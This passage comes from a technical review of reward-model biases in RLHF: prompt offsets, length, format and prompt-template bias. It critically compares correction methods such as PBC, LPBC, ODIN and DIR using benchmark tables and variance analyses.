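Wang and colleagues' examples only weakly support their claim that LPBC reduces the effect of length when poems, which are usually short, compete with other formats. For the healthy-eating prompt, the poem rises from fifth place to third under LPBC, but it does the same under PBC, which has no length correction. For the AI prompt, the poem is the longest of the five responses and ranks third under all three models.

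The scores also vary most across prompts under LPBC. Those of the three requested responses span 10.51 points, compared with 4.69 under the plain model and 0.84 under PBC. The paper does not state whether these scores are r or r − C. If they are r, subtracting C might still align them, but if they are r − C, LPBC left larger differences between these prompts than those it was meant to remove.

### Results after policy training

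For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the dialogue dataset RM-Static, which has about 76,000 training rows, and used them to train policies with PPO. The four benchmarks cover knowledge across many subjects (MMLU), difficult reasoning (BBH), reading comprehension (DROP) and truthfulness (TruthfulQA). The paper doesn't define its ± figures or give the number of runs behind them. It also doesn't report the averages in the last column, which are simple means of the four scores.

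| Reward model | MMLU | BBH | DROP | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.27 | 31.27 | 28.10 | 38.75 | 35.1 |
| Plain | 43.82 ± 0.63 | 31.65 ± 0.08 | 29.53 ± 0.39 | 36.57 ± 0.17 | 35.4 |
| ODIN | 42.29 ± 0.15 | 32.01 ± 0.52 | 29.82 ± 0.37 | 39.43 ± 0.66 | 35.9 |
| PBC | 43.84 ± 0.28 | 30.99 ± 0.01 | 31.61 ± 0.02 | 38.50 ± 0.22 | 36.2 |
| ODIN + PBC | 45.56 ± 0.14 | 31.32 ± 0.33 | 32.04 ± 0.33 | 40.80 ± 0.72 | 37.4 |
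| LPBC | 45.94 ± 0.48 | 32.04 ± 0.10 | 31.57 ± 0.26 | 38.75 ± 0.12 | 37.1 |

Compared with the plain reward model, PBC alone raises scores by about 2 points each on DROP and TruthfulQA, makes no difference on MMLU, and lowers the BBH score by 0.66 points. Training with the plain reward model had lowered the TruthfulQA score from 38.75 to 36.57, and PBC brings it almost back to 38.75.

LPBC and the simple combination of ODIN and PBC each score higher than the other on two of the four benchmarks in the table, and the simple combination has the higher average. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that LPBC performs best. LPBC has a clearer lead on both turns of the MT-Bench conversations.

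| Reward model | Average | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.09 | 3.95 | 2.22 |
| ODIN | 3.12 | 3.98 | 2.26 |
| PBC | 2.98 | 3.61 | 2.35 |
| ODIN + PBC | 3.21 | 4.22 | 2.20 |
| LPBC | 3.67 | 4.53 | 2.81 |

PBC alone scores worst of the five, although the differences among the first four are small and the paper gives no spreads for this test. All the scores are low, perhaps because the policies started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B rather than an instruction-tuned version.

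GPT-4 also preferred the LPBC policy's answers to those of the ODIN, PBC and ODIN + PBC policies, though ODIN + PBC came closest. But Wang and colleagues don't report how long the answers were, so we can't tell how much of this preference is due to length.

### Accuracy and the weight of the penalty

The reward models themselves were tested on the same four categories as in RewardBench. The weights in brackets apply to both of LPBC's penalties, and the last column is again a simple average.

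| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Chat Hard | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.66 ± 0.60 | 52.16 ± 1.30 | 41.89 ± 0.18 | 31.34 ± 0.00 | 53.8 |
| ODIN | 85.20 ± 0.13 | 47.94 ± 1.59 | 37.94 ± 0.27 | 30.96 ± 0.20 | 50.5 |
| PBC | 73.97 ± 1.18 | 55.35 ± 3.10 | 34.43 ± 1.19 | 34.40 ± 2.19 | 49.5 |
| ODIN + PBC | 89.11 ± 0.23 | 49.39 ± 0.89 | 40.35 ± 0.52 | 30.60 ± 0.26 | 52.4 |
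| LPBC (0.01) | 90.50 ± 0.26 | 45.80 ± 1.20 | 42.54 ± 0.36 | 28.79 ± 0.32 | 51.9 |
| LPBC (0.05) | 88.24 ± 1.50 | 51.30 ± 1.70 | 45.39 ± 1.07 | 28.69 ± 0.25 | 53.4 |
| LPBC (0.10) | 85.94 ± 0.39 | 49.80 ± 1.09 | 45.83 ± 0.45 | 27.76 ± 0.67 | 52.3 |

PBC alone lowers Chat by nearly 16 points, far more than the spreads. It raises Reasoning by about 3 points, but this is roughly the size of PBC's spread there. If the test compares responses to the same prompt, as RewardBench does, then neither subtracting C(x) nor shrinking all the gaps in proportion can have affected these figures. In that case, either the penalty changed which response scores higher, or the PBC runs went badly for some other reason. The second possibility deserves some weight, because ODIN and PBC each lower Chat when used alone but leave it almost unchanged when combined.

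The plain reward model has the highest average. Guessing would score 50 per cent on paired comparisons, so every model in the table does worse than chance on Chat Hard and Safety. Differences between such models are weak evidence of how the methods would affect a competent one.

To test how much the penalty weights matter, Wang and colleagues trained nine LPBC models, setting each weight to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Larger weights lowered accuracy on the preference data but somewhat improved the trained policies' scores on MMLU and DROP. The setting they used elsewhere, 0.05 for both, was not the best of the nine. The table above can't show which penalty lowers Chat and improves Chat Hard, because both weights increase together.

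Wang and colleagues say the loss of accuracy limits what the reward model can do. They also name a more fundamental limitation, which is that they have no proof that a calibrated model will rank off-format responses correctly, the problem PBC was meant to solve.

### How much of the gain comes from the offset

Comparing the policies trained with and without ODIN and PBC shows roughly how much each method contributes. On the average of the four ability benchmarks, ODIN alone adds 0.5 points over using neither method, PBC alone adds 0.8, and the two together add 2.0. PBC thus adds 0.8 points without ODIN and 1.5 with it. The average of these two gains is about 1.2 points, which leaves about 0.8 of the 2.0 points for ODIN.

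The gains divide differently on MT-Bench. PBC lowers the score by 0.11 without ODIN and raises it by 0.09 with ODIN, so on average it contributes almost nothing, and the combination's small gain of 0.12 comes from length control. LPBC scores 0.46 higher than ODIN + PBC. Both methods estimate an offset and control for length, so this extra gain must come from how LPBC joins the two corrections, or from chance.

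In both tests, PBC helps more when ODIN is present. This may be because offsets distort ODIN's correlation with length and PBC removes the distortion. If so, estimating the offset is mainly useful for improving the length correction, which may not require the second head. Each training pair already has two scores for the same prompt, so a developer could instead subtract the pair's mean score before calculating the correlation. Wang and colleagues did not try this.

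Subtracting the offset C(x) does not account for all of PBC's share of the gain. PBC also smooths scores across prompts and narrows reward gaps, and PPO already has a critic that can learn the offset. Two simple controls would separate these effects. One would train with the penalty but not subtract C(x). The other would replace the penalty with η_c d²/2, which narrows the gaps without estimating an offset.

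Evidence from other reward models also suggests that length is the bigger problem. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrected 33 reward models separately for length and for markdown features such as headings, lists and bold text. Both corrections helped nearly all the models, but correcting for markdown helped less. Markdown is only one kind of format, though, and a tech article and a journal entry may use the same layout.

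### Tests on newer models

Neither PBC nor LPBC seems to have been tested independently on a newer model. The closest test is in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which tested ODIN, but not PBC, on two models from 2024, using the same public dialogue dataset as Wang and colleagues. The win rates are corrected for length and measured against each model's own answers before preference training.

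| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, plain | Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | Gemma2-9B, plain | Gemma2-9B, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on preference data | 70.14 | 70.08 | 66.42 | 67.81 |
| Win rate, best of 8 | 68.25 | 71.38 | 62.91 | 63.46 |
| Win rate after DPO | 58.56 | 58.91 | 57.35 | 57.96 |
| MT-Bench after DPO | 4.44 | 4.53 | 3.53 | 3.81 |

ODIN's gains are small but consistent, and accuracy barely drops. Zhao and colleagues propose a more flexible method that lets the length bias follow a curve instead of a straight line. It did better than ODIN on all three downstream measures for both models, but they don't report the spread of their results, so the smallest differences may be noise.

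Lamparth and colleagues describe two re-implementations of ODIN that had less favourable results. In one, by Bu and colleagues, the ODIN policy won 28 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31 per cent, but its responses were shorter, at 206 tokens against 261. In the other, by Kim and colleagues, ODIN's length-controlled win rate was 12.19 per cent, compared with 18.97 per cent for the ordinary policy. The model had scored 16.97 per cent before reinforcement learning, so the ODIN training run may have failed.

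Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for biased rewards, not including PBC. They concluded that none had been shown to remove a bias without creating another, because none of the evaluations measured enough other features of the trained policy's responses. In their own experiment, they trained a Llama-3.2-3B policy with a length penalty, which shortened average responses from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy also expressed more confidence in its answers, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a benchmark such as MMLU would not have revealed the drop.

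## Keeping the responses and changing the prompt

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models by giving one prompt several responses. Mao and colleagues instead kept the responses and changed the prompt. They took pairs of responses from preference data and calculated each pair's reward gap under its own prompt and under other prompts drawn at random from the dataset. With QRM-Llama3-8B, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, the gaps under random prompts stayed centred on their original values on both datasets they tried. Both datasets were part of the model's training data.

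Suppose a reward model scores a physicist's explanation of why the sky is blue 2 points higher than a version written for young children when the user asks for a technical explanation. If the user instead asks for something to read to a four-year-old, the children's version should score higher. If the model still scores the physicist's explanation about 2 points higher, it ranks the two responses wrongly for the second prompt.

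A stable gap can be correct, however, since a clear, accurate text should score higher than a garbled one under most prompts. A stable gap also does not prove that the model ignores the prompt, because both scores could fall sharply under an unrelated prompt while the gap stayed the same.

### Why training allows it

There are far more possible responses than any dataset can contain, so a pair of responses typically occurs with only one prompt. A score that depends on the response alone, s(y), can therefore rank every pair correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss falls as s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) grows, and y⁻ is not preferred to y⁺ in any other comparison. The model would be forced to use the prompt only if the data also contained the same two responses under a second prompt, with the opposite label.

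A reward model could also usually infer the question from the response. A text about the scattering of blue light almost certainly answers a question about the sky, so the model could judge how well it answers that question without using the prompt. This works on the training data but fails when a policy writes a good answer to the wrong question.

### What the swap test can detect

To see which kinds of bias affect the test, write the score as

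r(x, y) = c(x) + s(y) + m(x, y),

where c(x) is the prompt offset, s(y) is the response-only preference, and m(x, y) depends on how the two fit together. Under another prompt x′, the gap between y₁ and y₂ is

s(y₁) − s(y₂) + m(x′, y₁) − m(x′, y₂).

The offset c(x′) cancels, so the swap test cannot detect a prompt offset, however large. The test does detect a response-only preference, because that preference contributes the same amount under every prompt.

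Prompt-template bias is harder to detect. If both responses are limericks, a 3-point penalty on limericks doesn't change the difference between their scores, whatever the prompt. To detect the bias, the two responses have to be in different formats, and the prompts have to request different formats. The table shows the score of a limerick minus that of a prose paragraph, both about a cat, for an invented model that adds 2 points when a response is in the requested format.

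| Bias added to the model | Prompt asks for a limerick | Prompt asks for prose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 |
| Any prompt offset | 2 | −2 |
| 3 points off limericks under every prompt | −1 | −5 |
| 3 points off limericks under limerick prompts only | −1 | −2 |

The last two models behave the same under the limerick prompt and differ only under the prose prompt. Random prompts would rarely separate them, because few ask for either format. Zhou and Li's benchmark has the necessary layout, with four styles of response and a prompt to suit each.

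If a penalty applies under every prompt, even this design cannot show where it came from. The third row looks the same whether the model learned the penalty from raters or developed it because raters never compared limericks with prose.

### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues turn the swap test into a measurement for each pair. They split the reward gap into a prompt-free gap, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related gap, which is the rest. In their conference slides, they explain the prompt-free gap as the model's preference when the prompt is unknown.

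An obvious way to compare two responses is to average each one's reward over many prompts and subtract one average from the other. Mao and colleagues reject this with an example in which the first response scores a million points higher than the second under 0.1 per cent of prompts and 1 point lower under the rest. The first response's average reward is 1,000 and the second's is about 1, although the second is nearly always better. They attribute this to the arbitrary level of rewards under different prompts, but both averages in their example cover the same prompts with the same weights, so any prompt-specific offsets would cancel. The misleading result comes instead from the million-point gap under a small share of prompts. Offsets would distort the comparison only if the two averages used different prompts or weights.

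Their alternative works with preference probabilities, which can't exceed 1. They define it using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one random quantity reveals about another, which is zero when the two are independent. Imagine drawing a label, "first response" or "second response", with the Bradley–Terry probability that each gap implies. The split should meet two conditions:

- The label from the prompt-related gap reveals nothing about the preference that the full model has after averaging over prompts.
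- The label from the prompt-free gap reveals as much about that averaged preference as about the model's preference under the specific prompt, so it contains no information that depends on the prompt.

A useless split also satisfies both conditions. If the prompt-related gap is infinite and the prompt-free gap is minus infinity, both labels are constant and carry no information. Mao and colleagues therefore also require the prompt-related label to be as unpredictable as possible.

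They prove that any prompt-free gap that depends only on the responses meets the second condition. They also prove that the whole problem is solved if, for each pair, the prompt-related gap favours neither response on average over prompts. Writing g_k for the full gap under prompt k, w_k for that prompt's weight and d for the prompt-free gap, this means finding the d for which

Σ_k w_k σ(g_k − d) = 1/2.

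The proof shows that this solution is optimal but not that it is unique, because the information conditions apply to the dataset as a whole. For example, the conditions would still hold if two pairs had the same averaged preference but the prompt-related gaps favoured the first response 60 per cent of the time in one pair and 40 per cent in the other. Requiring the gaps to favour the first response exactly half the time in every pair is a sensible extra choice, and it makes d a kind of average of the gaps that limits the influence of extreme values.

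### A worked search

The left side of the equation falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search can find the solution. Each step tries the midpoint of the current interval and keeps the upper half if the average is above one half, or the lower half otherwise. For example, suppose all rewards lie between −2 and 2, so every gap lies between −4 and 4, and the search starts with that interval. A pair has a gap of 3 under its own prompt, with a weight of 0.4, and gaps of 2, 1 and −1 under three other prompts, with weights of 0.2 each.

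| Trial value of d | Average preference | Next interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.757 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 0.456 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.542 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1.75 | 0.4995 | 1.5 to 1.75 |

Further steps converge to 1.75, so the pair's gap of 3 under its own prompt consists of a prompt-free gap of 1.75 and a prompt-related gap of 1.25.

The answer depends on the weights. In principle, each prompt's weight is the probability that it produced the two responses. Mao and colleagues draw prompts at random from the dataset and reweight each one by the probability of the two responses given that prompt. They can calculate this probability if they have the language model that wrote the responses. Otherwise, they give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remainder equally among the K − 1 other prompts.

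In the example, p is 0.4. Equal weights of 0.25 would lower the prompt-free gap to 1.34. With p = 1, the gap would be 3, and the method would attribute the whole preference to the responses. Mao and colleagues describe this case as a pessimistic estimate. The exact weights may be close to those at p = 1, because a long response is usually far more probable under its own prompt than under an unrelated one. The size of the measured prompt-free gap therefore depends partly on a conventional choice of weights. The paper does not give the values of p and K used for its results.

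### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

The method uses the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs to train on. It does not use the prompt-related gap as a reward, because the split assumes that the two parts add together, which may not be true of a real reward model.

At each step, the algorithm samples pairs and calculates the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. It trains on pairs whose gap is below a threshold and returns the others to the dataset, where it may draw them again a limited number of times. It sets the threshold by grouping recent gaps into a low and a high cluster and taking a moving average of the boundary between them.

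A negative prompt-free gap means the model tends to favour the rejected response whatever the prompt. Training on such a pair either corrects that tendency or teaches the model something about the prompt, and both are useful. When the prompt-free gap is large and positive, the model already ranks the pair correctly, perhaps for a poor reason such as length, and more training could make it rely on that reason more.

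Mao and colleagues first tried this on two artificial datasets built from SHP, a public preference dataset, using a reward model with a billion parameters. In the first dataset, the chosen response was the longer one in 80 per cent of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly for those pairs and fell for the rest, so the model was learning to reward longer responses. The new method trained more often on pairs with a shorter chosen response, and average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6 to 55.8 per cent.

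For the second dataset, they copied pairs, added an instruction about length to the prompt, and reversed the label. If the chosen response was the longer one, the added instruction was to respond as briefly as possible. The same two responses thus appeared under two prompts with opposite labels, which almost never happens in ordinary data. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4 per cent with ordinary training, 51.6 with the new method and 52.0 with ordinary training on the original pairs alone. The method therefore undid most of the damage from the copies. Their plots suggest that it also learned from the copies, but we cannot tell from a RewardBench score whether it followed the length instructions. All three averages are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

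The larger experiments compare the method with ordinary training and with RRM, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Small prompt-free gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| RewardBench, Mistral-7B | 66 | 70 | 75 |
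| AlpacaEval, best of 4 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 38.5 |
| AlpacaEval, best of 32 | 35.8 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| AlpacaEval, after DPO | 30.5 | 39.5 | 40.6 |

The standard deviations are 1 to 3 points on RewardBench and 0.6 to 2.1 on AlpacaEval. The gains over ordinary training are therefore fairly reliable, both on RewardBench and after DPO, but the lead over RRM after DPO could be due to chance.

The gains may not come from better use of the prompt. Mao and colleagues do not report a swap test on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they trained. A simpler possible explanation is that their method favors pairs the model has not yet learned. If gaps barely change when the prompt does, the prompt-free gap nearly equals the full gap, so choosing pairs with small prompt-free gaps is much the same as choosing pairs the model has not yet learned. Mao and colleagues discuss choosing pairs by the full gap but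 did not test it. Doing so would take less computation, since it needs two scores per pair and their method needs 2K.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

RRM changes the training data rather than the order in which the model sees it. Mao and colleagues say it adds artificial pairs in which responses appear under prompts they were not written for. They argue that training on such pairs can interfere with preferences people actually expressed, and they attribute their own method's better results to using mismatched prompts only for measurement. They ran this comparison themselves with RRM's public code, so it is not an independent test of either method.

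Responses borrowed from other prompts can provide evidence that ordinary pairs lack. Suppose the model must prefer a limerick about a cat to an explanation of why the sky is blue when the prompt asks for the limerick, but prefer the explanation when the prompt asks for that. A score that depends only on the response can't satisfy both comparisons. Each comparison still scores both responses under the same prompt, however, so these comparisons don't determine any of the prompt offsets.

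These pairs may not correct prompt-template bias, even though they place two formats under one prompt. The borrowed explanation is wrong in both topic and format, so the model can reject it on topic alone. The pairs give no direct evidence about how to score a response with the right topic but the wrong format, such as a prose paragraph about the cat.

### Preferring a format under every prompt

The best-documented response-only format preferences are for bold text and lists. *From Lists to Emojis* measured them by removing a formatting pattern from responses and having preference models choose between the versions with and without it. A model with no preference would choose the formatted version half the time. The reward model FsfairX-Llama-3-8B chose bold text 95.5 per cent of the time and lists 68.5 per cent, but chose the version with emojis only 15 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose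 the formatted version at least three quarters of the time for all six patterns.

A very small share of the labels can create such a preference. *From Lists to Emojis* started from 71,600 pairs without the patterns. Adding 0.7 per cent of pairs in which the bold version won raised the trained model's preference for bold text from 57.5 to 88.0 per cent. Adding the same proportion of pairs in which the list version won raised its preference for lists from 51.0 to 77.5 per cent.

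The starting figure of 57.5 per cent comes from a model that had seen no pairs with bold text during preference training. With 200 test pairs, it is about two standard errors above 50 per cent. It may be a small natural example of a format preference that no comparison in the data determined, though it could also be noise.

The 2024 paper explored a reward model with two heads as a remedy. The model's loss penalises linear correlation between the reward and the format, much as ODIN does for length, according to Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They propose DIR, which can also remove nonlinear relationships. For each training pair, DIR subtracts the network's final vector for one response from its vector for the other. A small classifier tries to predict from this difference which response has the unwanted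 feature. The classifier and the reward model are trained in turn, and the reward model's loss penalises differences that make this prediction possible.

Li and colleagues tested DIR on data they had biased by adding pairs that favoured bold text (0.7 per cent) and pairs that favoured lists (1.4 per cent). The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model preferred the formatted version. The two-head row is the method they call Format Decoupling, which is apparently the model from 2024.

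| Reward model | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| Ordinary training without the biased pairs | 49.0 | 52.5 |
| Two heads | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| DIR | 51.2 | 52.0 |

The 89.0 and 92.5 per cent measure how easily a model learns false labels, not how strong the preference is in ordinary reward models. All three remedies bring the figure close to 50 per cent, and the differences between them are too small to matter. On RewardBench, DIR beat the two-head model by 2.5 to 7.3 points in three of four categories and lost in the fourth, 93.0 to 97.2. Removing the biased pairs lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points in every category, a surprisingly large loss if only the injected pairs, about 2 per cent of the data, were removed.

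DIR could not correct prompt-template bias in a dataset such as RM-Template. If both responses in every pair have the requested format, neither has more of the unwanted feature, so the classifier has nothing to predict and the penalty has nothing to remove. A target of 50 per cent also makes sense only when the prompt does not call for a particular format, because a user who asks for a list should get one.

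Retraining a reward model is expensive, so Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) modified already trained models in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They looked for neurons whose activity correlated with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They fixed these neurons, less than 2 per cent of the total, at their median values whenever the model scored a response.

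The intervention raised RewardBench accuracy only slightly, from 88.96 to 89.13 per cent for one reward model and from 86.68 to 86.80 per cent for another. The preference for bold text also changed little. Each model chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. Among the pairs with different amounts of bold text, the share in which the best response had more fell from 65.25 to 64.97 per cent for the first model and rose from 67.13 to 68.27 per cent for the second. Policies trained on the modified models' choices improved, with length-controlled win rates 0.4 to 4.4 points higher on AlpacaEval, but these results are weak evidence that a reduction in format bias was the cause.

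### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting one preference can increase another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases, though not format bias specifically. *From Lists to Emojis* found that its preference for bold text was 77.5 per cent, down from 95.5 in FsfairX, while its preference for lists was 84.0 per cent, up from 68.5. Shinoda and colleagues observed something similar in policies trained with one of their two reward models. Two existing length corrections shortened responses but raised the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66 and 0.62. Neither correction raised that average with the other reward model.

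Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and format are correlated with each other and with quality. When a correction makes one of them less rewarding, a policy can still raise its score through the others. Their example, the length penalty described earlier, involves confidence rather than format. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. Reinforcement learning without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both the overconfidence and the drop in accuracy.

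The mechanism may be simpler than "substitution" suggests. Expressing doubt takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it directly, even if the reward model gives no extra reward for confidence. Lamparth and colleagues note this link between length and hedging. They found no significant change in a related feature, sycophancy, which they measured by how often the policy changed its answer to agree with the user.

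They prove that developers cannot tell from tests on a fixed set of responses how a correction will affect a policy after optimisation. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test responses but different starting policies. Every possible test on those responses gives the same result in all four cases, even a test that uses the true reward. After optimisation, one policy has improved without picking up another bias, one has improved but picked up another bias, one has exchanged one bias for another with no overall gain, and one has become worse because the correction went too far.

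Lamparth and colleagues recommend telling these outcomes apart by optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring quality and the features the correction did not target. DIR's bold and list tests use fixed responses, so they cannot rule out substitution. Mao and colleagues evaluated trained policies but report only win rates and benchmark scores. Shinoda and colleagues come closest to the recommendation. They trained two different language models and measured how all five features changed in one model's responses, but they did not measure confidence or sycophancy.

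## How much of a score belongs to the prompt

Tests that compare two responses to the same prompt cannot measure a prompt offset, because the offset leaves the difference between their rewards unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead measured how much scores vary from one prompt to another and compared that with how much human ratings of the same responses vary. They then changed the prompts to find out where the variation in scores came from.

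### A share computed by hand

Think of each score as an overall average plus a prompt effect, which all responses to a prompt have in common, plus a remainder for the individual response. If the prompt effects have variance σ_a² and the remainders σ_e², the between-prompt share is

σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_e²).

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the prompt's share of a score as an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of how alike the members of a group are. The table shows the usual calculation for the two models in the earlier example, which scored three explanations (prompt A) and three limericks (prompt B).

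| Quantity | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score for prompt A | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Mean score for prompt B | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Variance of the two means | 0.06 | 3.56 |
| Variance within prompts (σ_e²) | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Variance of the means minus σ_e²/3 (σ_a²) | −0.51 | 2.99 |
| Between-prompt share | −0.43 | 0.64 |

The subtraction is necessary because the means of three responses would differ somewhat by chance even if prompts had no effect. When the means happen to be closer together than chance would usually put them, the estimate is negative, which means the share is about zero. Two prompts give only a very rough estimate, but the example shows that an offset of 3 on one prompt can raise the share from about zero to 0.64 without changing the reward gaps or the loss. The share would also rise if the limericks really were much better than the explanations, so a high share does not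 by itself indicate a bias.

### Models vary more between prompts than raters do

The measurements use two public sets of rated responses from NVIDIA. On the validation part of HelpSteer2 (519 prompts with two responses each), six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had shares of 0.34 to 0.64, while human helpfulness ratings of the same responses had a share of −0.01. On the older HelpSteer (378 prompts with four responses each), fifteen reward models and three open language models that rated each response had shares of 0.45 to 0.65, against 0.26 for the human ratings. Two closed language models that also rated the responses had high shares too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 0.46 on HelpSteer2 and 0.60 on HelpSteer, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.50 and 0.55.

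Multi-turn conversations partly explain the HelpSteer2 figures. On single-turn prompts alone, the six models had shares of 0.28 to 0.45, still well above the share for the human ratings.

The constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined can't fully explain the prompt's share of the score. On HelpSteer2, that share was 0.45, 0.53 and 0.64 for the three models trained on pairwise preferences. It was 0.34, 0.51 and 0.57 for the three trained on ratings of single responses, which do constrain the overall level of a prompt's scores.

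A more controlled comparison suggests that the loss partly affects the prompt's share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with each kind of loss, using five random seeds. The shares ranged from 0.29 to 0.35 with squared error on the ratings and from 0.46 to 0.64 with the Bradley–Terry loss. The wider range across seeds is expected, since the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the prompt's share. However, the settings were tuned separately for each loss, and Bradley–Terry training with the squared-error settings gave an average share of only 0.41. Squared-error training also failed to reproduce the raters' near-zero share on new prompts.

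### Two rating procedures

The shares of 0.26 and about zero for human ratings come from procedures that differ in several ways. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a single 43-billion-parameter model wrote all four responses to each prompt. One annotator rated each response from 0 to 4, independently of the others. If the model handles a prompt badly, all four responses are likely to be poor, so the ratings will cluster by prompt.

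For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) always took the two responses to a prompt from different sources, which included human writers and models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters. At least three annotators rated each response, and they rated the two responses one after the other. The aim was for a much better response to get a much higher rating. Both changes tend to separate the two ratings. An annotator who gives the better response a 4 and the worse one a 2 on every prompt produces no differences in ratings between prompts, even if some prompts are much harder than others.

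Ratings of other attributes suggest the choice of sources matters. The human share for verbosity was 0.46 on HelpSteer's training data and zero on HelpSteer2's, perhaps because a single model fits its response length to the prompt, while different models tend to write at different lengths. The share for complexity was high on both, at 0.68 and 0.64, so rating two responses in sequence doesn't erase every difference between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say they cannot separate the effects of the sources, the raters and the procedure.

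Rating noise also lowers the human share on HelpSteer, because each response has its own rating error, which adds to the variance within prompts but not to σ_a². Dividing the observed share by the reliability of the ratings (the fraction of their variance that is not noise) gives a rough correction. HelpSteer has only one rating per response, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reliabilities from HelpSteer2. A reliability of 0.62 raises the share from 0.26 to 0.42, and the full range of plausible reliabilities gives shares from 0.32 to 0.55. At the top of that range, the human share is as large as the shares of many of the models.

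The same correction makes no difference on HelpSteer2, because dividing a share of about zero still gives about zero. The prompt's share is therefore clearly larger in the models' scores than in human ratings on HelpSteer2, but the size of the difference on HelpSteer is uncertain.

Not all of the variation between prompts is error. Across HelpSteer prompts, a model's mean score correlated with the mean human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When the two means came from different responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of half of the responses correlated with those of the other half at only 0.38, so the models came fairly close to the correlation that the ratings allow.

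### One instruction for every response

To test whether the clustering depends on the prompt's text, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored every response under a single fixed instruction, such as "Please respond," and grouped the new scores by the original prompts. An offset that depended only on the prompt would now be the same for every response, so its contribution to the clustering would disappear.

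The table gives each model's share under the original prompts and under the fixed instruction. The "correlation" columns compare each prompt's mean score in the two conditions.

| Reward model | HelpSteer2, original | HelpSteer2, fixed | HelpSteer2, correlation | HelpSteer, original | HelpSteer, fixed | HelpSteer, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
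| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| URM-8B | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Substantial clustering remains for every model, and for some it grows. The two Claude models' shares changed by 0.06 or less. Because the instruction is now constant, the remaining clustering must come from what the responses to a prompt have in common.

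The correlations weaken this result considerably. If two prompts average 3 and 1 under their own text and 1 and 3 under the fixed instruction, the share is the same but the order has reversed. For Tulu-3 and DPA on HelpSteer2, mostly the same prompts score high in both conditions, which supports the view that the clustering comes from the responses. For URM and Skywork-Llama, the two orders are almost unrelated, and on HelpSteer only Tulu-3 has a correlation above 0.2. The correlation between prompt means and human ratings on HelpSteer also fell, to between −0.03 and 0.15. One possible reason is that "Please respond." is a poor match for a text about light scattering, and a worse match for some topics than for others. The new clustering may partly reflect these differences.

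A further test took the network's internal vector for a response under the fixed instruction and used it to predict the mean score of its prompt under the original text. The predictions explained 40, 38 and 65 per cent of the variation for the three models tested. So the responses contain much of the information that determines a prompt's mean score, even where the scores change order. But a response usually reveals its question, so the predictor could also have recovered an offset that belongs to the question.

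The reverse test paired every prompt with the same polite reply, which thanked the user and promised to help. Across prompts, the correlation between this reply's score and the mean score of the real responses was 0.26 to 0.40 for the three models trained on preferences and −0.30 to 0.18 for the three trained on ratings. If the prompt alone shifted scores by a large amount, these correlations should have been strongly positive, unless differences in how well the reply suits each prompt hid the effect.

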